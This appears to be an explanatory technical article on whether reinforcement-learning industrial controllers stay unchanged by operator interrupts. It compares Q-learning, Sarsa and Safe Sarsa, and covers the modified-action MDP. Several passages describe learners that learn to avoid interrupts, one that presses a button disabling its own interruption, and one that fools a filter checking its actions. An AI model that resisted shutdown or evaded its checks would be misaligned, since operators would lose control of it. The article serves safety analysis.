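# Whether learned industrial controllers stay unchanged by operator interrupts

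## What does it mean for a learned controller to be interruptible?

An industrial controller reads measurements from a plant and sends back commands, such as to open a valve, start a boiler or hold a temperature. Engineers usually write the rules that turn measurements into commands. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program works out these rules itself by trying actions and adjusting its behaviour according to a numerical score. Researchers have applied it to heating and cooling networks, polymer reactors and crystallisers, mostly in simulation, though a few learned controllers have run real equipment.

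A learned controller is interruptible if an operator or a protective system can replace or block its actions. Any event in which this happens is an *interrupt*. For example, an operator can switch the unit to manual, and a protective system can reject a command or shut the unit down. The *proposed action* is the controller's output, and the *executed action* is what the plant receives. An interrupt can make the two differ.

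Calling a controller interruptible can mean that its stop button reliably brings the plant to a safe state, or that after a hundred stops the controller still runs the plant as it would have without them. Neither property guarantees the other. A relay that cuts power to a pump will do so whatever the software has learned, but software that keeps learning may drift away from the conditions in which the relay opens. A controller unaffected by interrupts may still have a stop button that doesn't work because of a corroded contact.

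*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) formally makes the same distinction. Engineers can make any controller interruptible by adding a rule that switches it to a different behaviour on command, but the rule may change what the controller learns. A controller has *safe interruptibility* if, despite repeated interrupts, it comes to act as if no interrupt would ever happen again.

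### How a controller learns from a score

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that ran the high-temperature heating network of the ETA Research Factory, a testbed with real equipment. The network has two combined heat and power units (which burn gas to make heat and electricity), a gas boiler, and a heat store that the controller can charge or discharge. Every 180 seconds, the controller picks one of three settings for each of the four components, giving 81 possible combinations.

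A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard description of such a task. It has *states* (here the tank temperatures, the heat demand, the electricity price and which units are running), *actions* (the 81 combinations), probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a *reward*, a number the controller receives after every step. In the ETA network, the reward adds up energy and maintenance costs and penalties for things such as missed temperatures and frequent switching. "Markov" means that the probabilities for what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Real plants meet this condition only roughly. For example, the ETA controller cannot work out from three sensors how much heat a tank of layered hot and cold water holds.

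A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The learner looks for the policy that collects the most total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count. A controller that makes a decision every 180 seconds takes 480 steps a day, so with γ = 0.99 a saving made this time tomorrow counts for less than one percent of the same saving made now. Lademann and colleagues list a discount factor that underweights the future as one likely reason why their controller failed to exploit swings in the electricity price.

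Many learners do not search for the policy directly. They estimate an *action value*, Q(s,a): the discounted total to expect after taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, illustrate this with a small grid whose cells are combinations of temperature and concentration. From the middle cell, the action "high coolant flow" moves the process to a cooler cell 90 percent of the time and leaves it where it was the other 10 percent. With a good estimate of Q for every pair of cell and action, control is just a matter of looking up the best action for the current cell. (Bloor and colleagues, like most control engineers, count costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. The mathematics is the same with the sign flipped, though the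 sign turns out to matter for interrupts.)

The estimates start out wrong, and a controller that always takes the action with the best current estimate may never learn that another action is better. Learners therefore *explore*. In the simplest method, the controller takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best estimate.

Exploration raises an awkward question. If the controller sometimes acts at random, should Q describe the value of behaving that way, random moves included, or the value of the best behaviour? *On-policy* learning estimates the value of the policy that is producing the data, and the standard case is an algorithm called Sarsa. *Off-policy* learning estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced, and the standard case is Q-learning. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the two algorithms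 make these updates, where α sets the size of the correction:

Sarsa: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ], where a′ is the action that actually comes next

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a) ], where the maximum runs over all actions available in s′

Suppose a step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. In the next state, the controller's best action has a value of 10, but an operator takes over and imposes an action with a value of 4. Q-learning moves its estimate for the earlier step towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while Sarsa moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The takeover therefore lowers Sarsa's target for the earlier step but doesn't affect Q-learning's. The formal results on interruptibility build on this difference, and they require several further conditions.

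### What interrupts a plant

Manual takeover is the most familiar interrupt. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) sorts human interventions in automated processes by the effort they demand: pausing the automation until a situation has passed, taking over fine-grained control by hand for a while, or temporarily changing a threshold or rule. Herrmann distinguishes these from an emergency stop, which ends the process, because they are temporary and the automation then resumes. Changing a threshold leaves the controller in charge, so it isn't strictly an interrupt, although it may well change what the controller does next.

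Protective systems interrupt a controller automatically. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes trips from interlocks. A *trip* detects that the plant has passed a set point related to its safe operating limits and acts to return it to a safe state. It should not reset itself unless the designers can justify that. An *interlock* stops an operator or control system from taking an action that might start a hazard, and it releases by itself once the condition clears. An interlock may therefore block one command and release by the next step, whereas a trip can take the controller out for as long as people need to find the cause and restart. An emergency shutdown goes further and may halt a whole unit.

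Planned outages differ from other interruptions because they are known in advance. A good controller should take them into account, for example by not starting a long batch an hour before maintenance. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, the 2016 paper that introduced safe interruptibility, Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions to future work and suspect that these may need a completely different solution.

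The ETA network shows a milder and probably common kind of interrupt. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C in production mode, the building automation system switches back to the old rule-based controller, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature is back in range. The ETA controller also cannot switch off a heat and power unit until the unit has run for three hours, but this is not an interrupt, because the software removes the option before the controller chooses rather than overriding an action it has proposed.

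The rule-based fallback sits in the same automation layer that carries out ordinary control. HSE asks for more from a protective system, which should be sufficiently independent of the control system. Designers can achieve this with separate sensors and wiring, different technology, and separation from shared utilities such as power. A fault in the control system should not also disable the protection against it. Separation has a second benefit for a learned controller, because a controller with no connection through which it could alter the trip cannot learn to switch it off.

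The controller can still learn to influence *when* the trip acts, because the trip responds to the process, which the controller changes. Operators are more exposed to this influence than the trip is. HSE treats an operator who must act on an alarm as part of the safety system, and what that operator sees on the screen depends partly on how the controller has been running the plant.

### The robot in the rain

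Orseau and Armstrong introduce the learning problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can stay indoors and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Carrying has the higher reward because it matters more to the owner, so the robot should learn to do it. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human hurries out, shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the robot gets a reward of 0 for that attempt.

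Outdoor work now gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.5, and the unrewarded walk outside lowers this slightly. Sorting indoors gives 0.6. A robot that learns from experience will therefore stay indoors, even on dry days if it cannot tell in advance which days will be dry.

Nobody changed the reward. The human altered the task by stepping in, and the robot correctly solved the altered task. Orseau and Armstrong propose modeling the human's intervention as a second policy instead of as part of the environment. This *interruption policy* chooses the robot's actions while the interrupt lasts. The *base policy* is the robot's own rule for choosing actions when nothing overrides it, and interrupts should leave it unchanged.

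A safely interruptible robot can earn less reward than the indoor robot. If the human really will fetch the robot every time it rains, staying inside earns more, but a safely interruptible robot will keep going out in the rain. Accepting this loss only makes sense if the interrupts are external to the task, for instance because they belong to a training period or because the supervisor wants to stay free to step in or not. If an interrupt carries real information about the task, such as that rain damages robots, that information belongs in the reward.

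In an invented example, a reactor earns a margin of 10 an hour at 182 °C and 8 an hour at 175 °C. Both temperatures are safe, but 182 °C is close to an alarm, which makes operators nervous. In three hours out of ten they take over and cool the reactor, and those hours earn 2 each. The average margin at 182 °C drops to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so a controller that learns from these results settles at 175 °C. The plant then earns a fifth less than it could at 182 °C without takeovers. Manual takeovers also become less frequent, so on a monthly chart the controller appears to be improving. If a new shift is more relaxed about the alarm, the controller may take a long time to adjust because it now rarely runs at 182 °C.

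### Avoiding interrupts and seeking them

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) ask for systems that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. They argue that if a shutdown counts as a total future reward of zero, a learner that expects a positive total from carrying on gains by preventing the shutdown, and one that expects a negative total gains by causing it.

Plant controllers often receive negative rewards, because engineers tend to score them by cost. The simulated ETA controller collected a total reward of −1,345 over 90 days, and the rule-based controller −1,839. If the software records a shutdown as zero cost, the shutdown scores better than any hour of ordinary running. Designers can fix this by penalizing lost production, but they have to remember to include the penalty.

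The fallback can also earn more reward than the learned controller. In a three-day trial on the real ETA network, the rule-based controller scored −95 and the learned one −297, although the comparison is rough because the two runs started from different tank temperatures. A controller that kept learning from such data, and counted the hours under the fallback as its own, might learn to hand over control. Whether it would push the tank towards its limits to do so depends on how heavily the reward penalises the temperatures on the way there. The ETA controller could not have learned this behaviour from the trial, since it had learned in simulation.

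A controller should stay away from the hazard rather than from the trip, and a reward that penalizes dangerous temperatures will teach it to do so whether or not a trip exists. A controller that learns from the interrupt itself picks up whatever goes along with interrupts, which may be the hazard but may also be one cautious operator, a badly placed alarm or a faulty sensor. In the worst case, the controller learns to prevent the intervention while the danger remains. Leike and colleagues built a small simulation of this problem, in which the robot scores best by taking a detour to a button that disables its own interruption.

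Pausing learning during a stop does not reliably prevent a controller from learning to avoid stops. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) points out that a robot exploring at random may happen to lock a door or disable its operator, and find that its trials then last longer and earn more reward. It can learn this without any awareness of the stop button, from experience gathered while learning was switched on.

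A controller that seeks interrupts causes avoidable trips. Each trip reduces production and places a *demand* on the protective system, meaning an occasion on which it has to work. Protective systems sometimes fail on demand, so a controller that relies on them makes an accident more likely even if it never interferes with them.

### Learning online, from logs, or not at all

How much of this applies to a given plant depends on when its controller learns.

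A controller that learns online updates its estimates while the plant is running, so an interrupt can affect its behaviour within minutes. Whether it is interruptible depends on which action the algorithm uses in the update after an override, and on whether the controller still explores enough of the plant when people keep stopping it. Orseau and Armstrong wrote their theory for this case. Lademann and colleagues think online learning on the ETA network looks feasible, but leave it for future work because it would need safe exploration and much greater data efficiency.

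Periodic retraining on plant logs is slower and easier to overlook. Off-policy methods suit it because, as Bloor and colleagues note, they can learn from historical process data produced by another control strategy. If a log holds only the executed action, an operator's takeover may look like the controller's own choice, and if it holds only the proposed action, the plant's response will seem to follow from a command it never received. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that discarding the interrupted stretches to avoid these errors is also likely to introduce a bias. The retrained controller then produces the next batch of logs, and the reactor that drifted from 182 to 175 °C over weeks of online learning could drift as far in two or three annual updates.

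A frozen controller does not learn during operation, so interrupts cannot change its policy. Orseau and Armstrong likewise say that a learner is safely interruptible if it first converges on the best policy and the means of interrupting it is added afterwards. The remaining questions are whether the stop works, how the plant behaves when the controller takes over again, and what the controller learned before it was frozen. A controller trained in a simulator could still learn a response to interrupts. The ETA controller's training reward included a term for the early end of an episode, and if a simulator ends an episode whenever the plant leaves its limits, the controller learns about something very like a trip before it has run any real equipment. A frozen controller may also be retrained later. Lademann and colleagues expect that worn equipment, added components and new energy tariffs may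 call for repeated retraining, and they name learning from recorded operating data as their next step.

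## What has been proved for Q-learning and Sarsa?

Orseau and Armstrong proved three results about controllers that keep learning while people interrupt them. Q-learning eventually acts as if no interrupt would ever happen again. Sarsa doesn't, but a small change to its update rule fixes this. All three results assume that learning continues forever and that the plant is simple enough for the learned values to fit in a table.

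### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong specify interrupts with three ingredients, ⟨I, θ, πᴵᴺᵀ⟩. The *initiation function* I picks out the situations that call for an interrupt. On a plant, I(s) might be 1 when the pressure is above a limit or when the operator's panel has sent a stop signal, and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ might close a feed valve. The third ingredient, θ, is a compliance probability: the chance that the controller actually gives way when I calls for it. If π is the base policy, the plant receives its actions from the *interruptible policy*

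INTθ(π)(a|s) = θ I(s) πᴵᴺᵀ(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

With I(s) = 1 and θ = 0.9, the interruption policy chooses the action 90% of the time and the base policy chooses it the other 10%. With θ = 0, interrupts have no effect.

θ and I describe how the controller reacts once the signal has arrived, and its designers choose both. Orseau and Armstrong explicitly say that θ is not how often someone presses the button. The designers need θ below 1 because a controller that always obeys the signal in some state never learns what its other actions would do there. The proofs therefore require a stop that sometimes fails by design, which most plant engineers will find strange, though they let θ rise towards 1 as learning goes on.

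Treating an interrupt as a policy means the learner's data still correctly describe how the plant responds to actions. The learner records an interrupted step like any other, as a state, executed action, reward and next state, and a closed valve has the same effect on the plant whoever closed it. In the warehouse story, the human instead changed what followed from the action "go outside", and the robot could not separate that change from the ordinary consequences of going outside.

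### What the definition requires

Orseau and Armstrong distinguish two optimal policies for a controller that people interrupt. The policy π∗ collects the most reward if nobody ever interrupts, and the *int-optimal* policy collects the most reward given that the interrupts will continue. The warehouse robot that stays indoors follows the int-optimal policy, but safe interruptibility requires convergence to π∗.

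Interrupts also change which states a learner visits, so after a while an interrupted learner and an undisturbed one may be in quite different situations. The definition avoids this problem by comparing two policies from the same point in the same history. Let hₜ be everything that has happened up to time t under the interruptible policy. Let V(π | hₜ) be the discounted reward to expect from following π from then on, with no further interrupts. The base policy π is *asymptotically safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ, there is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 such that

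V(π∗ | hₜ) − V(π | hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

Under the strong version of the definition, if the interrupts stopped for good at some late time, the base policy would do almost as well from then on as the best policy could. The weak version requires only that the gap between the two policies, averaged over all steps so far, go to zero, which allows for a learner that never quite stops experimenting.

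The definition is strict in that it covers every pattern of interrupts, including those of a malicious operator who presses the button whenever the plant is running well. It is weak in another respect, because both values leave out future interrupts. A controller can therefore satisfy the definition even if the plant yields very little reward when it is interrupted.

### One term of difference

The two updates differ only in the target they move an estimate towards, which is r + γ max Q(s′,·) for Q-learning and r + γ Q(s′,a′) for Sarsa. Neither target contains a term for interrupts, but Sarsa's a′ comes from the interruptible policy.

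Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Model-Free RL*, a set of lecture notes, splits Sarsa's target in a way that makes the effect visible:

r + γ Q(s′,a′) = r + γ max Q(s′,·) + γ [ Q(s′,a′) − max Q(s′,·) ]

The first two terms on the right are Q-learning's target. The bracket is a bias that is zero when the next action is the best one and negative otherwise. Without interrupts, only exploration makes the bracket negative. As exploration fades, the bias averages out to zero, and Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) first proved this in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*.

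Interrupts don't become rarer over time, because θ rises towards 1 and the interruption policy eventually chooses almost every action in the states where I(s) = 1. If the action it chooses is worse than the best one, the bias in Sarsa's target never goes away.

The proof for Q-learning, Theorem 14 in the paper, starts from an idealised version of the update. Suppose someone knew all the plant's transition probabilities and replaced every entry in the table at once:

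new Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (average over next states s′ of max Q(s′,·))

This operation is a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two tables to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, a largest error of 10 falls to at most 9, then 8.1, and drops below 1 after 22 rounds. Repeating the operation therefore makes every starting table converge to Q∗, the table of true optimal values. Q-learning applies the same operation to one entry at a time, using a single observed next state instead of the average, and a shrinking learning rate averages out the resulting noise.

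The operation uses the rewards, the transition probabilities, γ and a maximum, but not θ, I or πᴵᴺᵀ. So interrupts can change how often the learner updates an entry, but not the value it converges to. Once the entries are right and exploration has faded, the base policy picks the best action in every state, as the definition requires.

This proof relies mainly on the convergence of Q-learning, which is very well established. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) verified a version of the convergence result in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Orseau and Armstrong derive interruptibility from convergence in only a few lines.

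For Sarsa, the idealised update under interrupts is

new Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (average over s′ of [ θ I(s′) × (average of Q(s′,·) under πᴵᴺᵀ) + (1 − θ I(s′)) × max Q(s′,·) ])

This is a contraction too, so Sarsa also converges. But the formula now includes θ, I and πᴵᴺᵀ, so the values in Sarsa's final table are those for a plant that people will keep interrupting. Sarsa is therefore not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense (Theorem 15). It correctly estimates the value of the interruptible policy, but safe interruptibility requires the value of the base policy.

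### A worked example with two states

Orseau and Armstrong prove the negative result with one plant in which Sarsa fails. The plant has two states, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a and b, with a discount factor of 0.5. In s₁, action b earns a reward of 0.9 and leaves the plant in s₁, while action a earns 1 and moves the plant to s₂. In s₂, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. Interrupts happen only in s₂, where they force b.

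Without interrupts, the best policy is always to take a. It earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Always taking b in s₁ earns 0.9 at every step, a total of 1.8.

Now let interrupts take effect in s₂ with probability θ. A controller that starts in s₁ and always proposes a still earns 1 on its first step. On the second step it earns 1 only if no interrupt takes effect, so that step is worth 0.5 × (1 − θ) on average. All later steps together are worth at most 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, and slightly less in practice because some of them may be interrupted too. At θ = 0.5 the total is therefore below 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, and at higher θ it is lower still. Always taking b in s₁ is still worth 1.8, since the controller never enters s₂ and never meets an interrupt. A learner that counts the interrupts will switch to b. (The paper uses θ = 0.5 as its threshold, but the same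 sum falls below 1.8 as soon as θ reaches 0.4.)

A single update shows how Q-learning and Sarsa differ in their response to an interrupt. Suppose both start with the correct uninterrupted values, which are 2 for a and 1.9 for b in s₁, and 2 for a and 1 for b in s₂. (Action b is worth 1.9 in s₁ because the controller goes back to a afterwards.) The controller takes a in s₁ and arrives in s₂, where an interrupt forces b. Q-learning's target for the first step is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so its estimate doesn't change. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interrupts take effect half the time, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, and its estimate for a in s₁ soon drops below its estimate for b.

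| Long-run estimate in s₁, with θ at 0.5 or more | Action a | Action b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | a |
| Sarsa | below 1.75 | 1.8 | b |

If the interrupts then stop for good, Sarsa's base policy collects 1.8 out of a possible 2. The gap of 0.2 stays the same however long the learning has run, so Sarsa fails both the weak and strong versions of the definition.

In the limit, interrupts of this kind can lower Sarsa's estimates but not raise them, because the interruption policy chooses among the same actions as the controller and can at best match the highest-valued one. Sarsa can therefore learn to avoid interrupts, but under these assumptions it won't settle on seeking them. A controller would seek interrupts only if the assumptions didn't hold, because the software records a shutdown as zero cost, the fallback has actions that the controller lacks, or the controller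 hasn't yet learned to do better than its fallback.

### Repairing Sarsa

The repair follows directly from the diagnosis. In what Orseau and Armstrong call *Safe Sarsa*, the update has the same form as Sarsa's, but a′ is a fresh draw from the base policy in the next state, whether or not the plant receives that action:

Safe Sarsa: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ], with a′ drawn from π

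In the two-state example, an interrupt in s₂ still forces b, but the base policy would nearly always have chosen a there, so the target for the earlier step is nearly always 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The idealised update now matches that of Sarsa without interrupts and no longer depends on θ. By Theorem 17, Safe Sarsa has the same strong guarantee as Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, later proved matching convergence results for a broader class of overrides, which they model as modified-action MDPs.

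The change is small, but programmers could easily get it backwards. The software must update the entry for the *executed* action, because that action produced the reward and the next state, but the look-ahead must use an action from the *base policy*. The software therefore has to keep selecting an action from the base policy throughout an interrupt, even though it doesn't send that action to the plant.

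Q-learning needs no repair, but one reason to use Safe Sarsa instead is that Sarsa's value estimates include the effects of its own exploration. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example with a discount factor of 0.9 in which moving right is worth 75.8 and moving left 74.9. If the learner acts at random half the time, moving left becomes better, by 58.8 to 58.6, because a random action after moving right often lowers the return. A controller that will keep exploring on real equipment should probably be cautious in this way.

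Safe Sarsa ought to keep the caution and lose only the response to interrupts, because its base policy includes the exploratory moves. Theorem 17 doesn't strictly cover this use, since it requires exploration to fade away. Singh and colleagues proved that ordinary Sarsa converges when certain standard kinds of exploration continue forever. Their argument appears to extend to Safe Sarsa, whose final values would then not depend on the interrupts but would no longer be Q∗.

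### What the proofs assume

The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa need all of the following:

- The plant has a finite number of states and actions, and the learner keeps a separate table entry for each pair of them.
- The plant is *communicating*, which means that the controller can get from any state to any other in finite time.
- Rewards stay between fixed limits.
- For every state and action, the learning rates α add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
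- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often in spite of the interrupts, while the base policy's own exploration fades to nothing.
- An interrupt replaces the action and leaves everything else alone. The learner still observes the true state, the true reward and the executed action.

(Orseau and Armstrong also let I and πᴵᴺᵀ depend only on the current state, but mostly to simplify the proofs.)

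A plant is not communicating if it can change irreversibly, for example if an impurity can permanently poison a catalyst. Convergence needs some condition of this kind. In *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen (2025) construct a process that visits some states only a finite number of times. From some starting tables, the learner's error never falls below a fixed amount, whatever the learning rates.

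The condition on learning rates keeps α from shrinking so fast that the estimates stop changing before they reach the right values, or so little that noise keeps them fluctuating forever. A rate of 1/n at the n-th update of an entry satisfies both halves of the condition, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. A constant rate such as 0.1 fails the second half. Engineers still often choose constant rates, because a plant changes as it ages and a learner with a rate near zero can't keep up with those changes.

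Interrupts most directly affect the exploration condition. In a state with m actions where I(s) = 1, each action is guaranteed only a probability of (1 − θ) × ε/m, the chance that the controller ignores the interrupt and then picks that action while exploring. For the learner to try the action infinitely often, these probabilities must add up to infinity over its visits to the state. Singh and colleagues showed that ε = c/n is enough without interrupts, where n is the number of visits and c is a constant. With interrupts, if ε and 1 − θ both shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², so the sum would be finite and the learner might stop trying the action. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let each shrink like 1/√n, so that the product shrinks like 1/n. Alternatively, both can shrink like 1/log t, where t is the total number of steps so far.

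These schedules are very slow. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that they are built for the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and suggests faster ones for practical use. The faster schedules seem reasonable for a plant where takeovers are rare and scattered, but less so where takeovers cluster in the same few states, as they would around an alarm limit.

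The last assumption in the list allows the update to stay independent of θ. The 2017 paper just mentioned turns it into a general test. A learning rule is *neutral* if the update doesn't depend on θ and if, given the state, action and current estimates, the rest of the recorded experience doesn't depend on θ either. Q-learning passes because it records only the state, action, reward and next state. Sarsa fails because its record includes the next action. Q-learning would also fail if the interrupt changed the recorded reward or put the wrong action in the log.

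### No guarantee at any finite time

These theorems all describe behavior in the limit. None of them gives a number of steps after which the base policy is within 5 percent of the best one, or any guarantee about the policy after a year of operation. Before the limit, interrupts can affect a Q-learner because they change which states it visits and which actions it tries. A Q-learner that has been interrupted on every visit to s₂ so far has no data on what action a earns there, and it may avoid s₂ for that reason. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that interrupts may bias decisions during learning, and they prove only that the bias vanishes with time.

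Recent work on the speed of Q-learning gives some idea of how long this could take. Nanda and Chen derive what they describe as the first finite-time bound for Q-learning with a changing policy under minimal assumptions. Their learner acts uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise follows a softmax policy, which favours actions with higher estimates but doesn't always take the highest. They don't consider interrupts, and they know of no finite-time analysis for the ε-greedy exploration that Orseau and Armstrong use.

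In their bound, the number of steps needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many steps. The bound rises much faster as the exploration rate ε falls, because it contains the factor (m/ε)^(4r+2). Here m is the number of actions, and r is a whole number, at least 1, that is larger when it takes more steps to move between the plant's states. Halving ε multiplies the bound by at least 64. For a controller with 81 actions, like the one on the ETA heating network, and ε = 0.1, this factor alone is at least 810⁶, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. For comparison, a controller that acts every 180 seconds makes about 175,000 decisions a year.

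That is a worst-case bound, and real learners usually do far better. But a safety case can't rely on typical performance, and interrupts cut the guaranteed chance of trying an action from ε/m to (1 − θ) × ε/m in the states where people step in. If a similar bound holds for interrupted learners, it will be worse, and increasingly so as θ approaches 1.

### Beyond tables

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for a far more general learner, an idealised one from Lattimore and Hutter that no computer could run. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic models of its surroundings, follows the best policy for the first model that fits everything observed so far, and occasionally acts at random for a stretch. Orseau and Armstrong make these stretches more frequent, which lets θ rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), and prove that the learner is then safely interruptible in the weak sense in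 every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. This is a good counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently capable learner must resist a stop button. It is less relevant to plants, where sensor noise alone breaks the assumption of determinism. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantees, and whether *policy-search* methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of deriving it from action values, can easily be made safely interruptible. On the second question, Langlois and Everitt later showed that policy-search methods that maximise total reward do take interrupts into account.

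## Does off-policy learning guarantee indifference to interrupts?

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa suggest that interrupts affect what on-policy learners learn but not what off-policy learners learn. Leike and colleagues say much the same, reasoning that off-policy algorithms don't depend on which policy produces their data. Such a rule would be convenient for engineers, since textbooks label most algorithms as on-policy or off-policy.

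Leike and colleagues tested two neural-network learners in their simulation of the robot and the button that disables its interruption. The on-policy learner, A2C, learned to press the button, and the off-policy learner, Rainbow, did not. But the researchers had first switched Rainbow from its usual multi-step updates to one-step updates. A multi-step update adds up the rewards of several steps before using Rainbow's own estimate of what follows, and those rewards depend on the actions actually taken. With three-step updates, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid a situation in which random moves would replace most of its later actions, but it did not learn this with one-step updates.

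Langlois and Everitt show that the rule also fails for on-policy learners. One version of Sarsa, which they classify as on-policy, learns the same behaviour as Q-learning. In their account, one can predict how a learner responds to interrupts from its *objective*, the condition that its policy and value estimates satisfy once learning has finished.

### The modified-action MDP

An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the plant receives whatever action the policy picks. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption by adding one ingredient to the standard five. A *modified-action MDP* consists of

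(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ)

S and A are the states and actions, P_S gives the next-state probabilities, R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The new term, P_A(a | π, s), is the probability that the plant receives action a in state s when the base policy is π. If nothing overrides the controller, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a|s). Orseau and Armstrong's interruptible policy is another special case of P_A.

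P_A can depend on the whole policy, whereas in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, whether an interrupt occurs depends only on the plant's state. The wider definition covers an interlock that reacts to one particular command, and a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internals before letting it run. It also covers events that few people would call interrupts, such as a defective actuator or the rounding errors from compressing a network to fit small hardware.

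A controller can reduce the reward it loses to such overrides in two ways. It can steer the plant towards states where overrides are rarer or milder, as the reactor controller does when it settles at 175 °C to avoid alarming its operators. Langlois and Everitt call the motive for this an *adversarial state incentive*. It can also change the action it proposes at the current step so that the override doesn't trigger, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. They mention an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which a learner found inputs that fooled the learned filter checking its actions.

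### Four objectives

Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives. In an ordinary MDP, all four lead to an optimal policy. With overrides, they come apart.

*Reward maximisation* looks only for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Evolution strategies do this by trying random variations of a policy, adding up the reward each one collects and moving towards the better ones. They have no step-by-step update, so there is no next action to choose. If an override lowers the total, the policy scores worse, whatever the reason, so both incentives are present.

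Q-learning's final table satisfies *Bellman optimality*, meaning that the idealised update no longer changes any entry. The update uses the next action with the highest value, even if the plant would never receive that action. Because the update doesn't contain P_A, the final table is the same as for a plant without overrides. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning from state-dependent interrupts to overrides of any kind.

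*Virtual policy value* replaces the maximum with an action drawn from the base policy π. Its algorithm, *virtual Sarsa*, uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa. P_A is again absent, and the policy is the best one for the plant without overrides once exploration has faded.

*Empirical policy value* instead draws the next action from P_A, so the update uses the action the plant actually receives. Ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call *empirical Sarsa*, does this. It accounts for later overrides but not for one at the current step, because Q(s,a) is the value of action a given that the plant carries it out.

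| Objective | Example | Next action in the update | Response to interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | None | To present and later ones |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Highest-valued action | None |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Drawn from the base policy | None |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The executed action | To later ones only |

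An invented example shows the differences. A controller picks either a slow recipe, worth 5 in total, or a fast one. With the fast recipe, it must then set a valve, earning 10 for opening it to 90 percent, 8 for 70 percent and 2 for closing it. An interlock always accepts 70 percent, but when the controller proposes 90 percent, it closes the valve instead nine times out of ten. The run ends after the valve is set, so the example leaves out discounting.

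Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value the fast recipe at 10, so they choose it and propose 90 percent, but they earn only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 on average. Empirical Sarsa also ranks 90 percent above 70 percent, because the controller earns 10 whenever the valve actually opens to 90 percent. But its value for the fast recipe includes the times the valve was closed and comes to 2.8, so it picks the slow recipe and earns 5. An evolution strategy that finds the best policy picks the fast recipe, proposes 70 percent and earns 8.

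Langlois and Everitt use a single theorem to prove that the three table-based algorithms converge. It covers any update with the target r + γ Q(s′,a′), where some rule supplies a′. The estimates converge if this rule approaches a fixed limit, some table of values is consistent with that limit, and the usual conditions on learning rates and exploration hold. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa choose a′ differently, but both converge to Q∗.

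Empirical Sarsa may have no consistent table of action values to converge to. In one example with γ = 0.9, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and returns the controller to the same state. An override forces action 2 only when the policy is certain to choose action 3. As long as the controller sometimes picks action 1, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the controller should always choose action 3. Once it does, the override applies, action 3 is worth only −0.8, and the controller should go back to action 1. A supervisor who stepped in only when a controller had become completely predictable could cause this problem. It can't arise when interrupts depend only on the plant's state, because Sarsa's idealised update is then a contraction.

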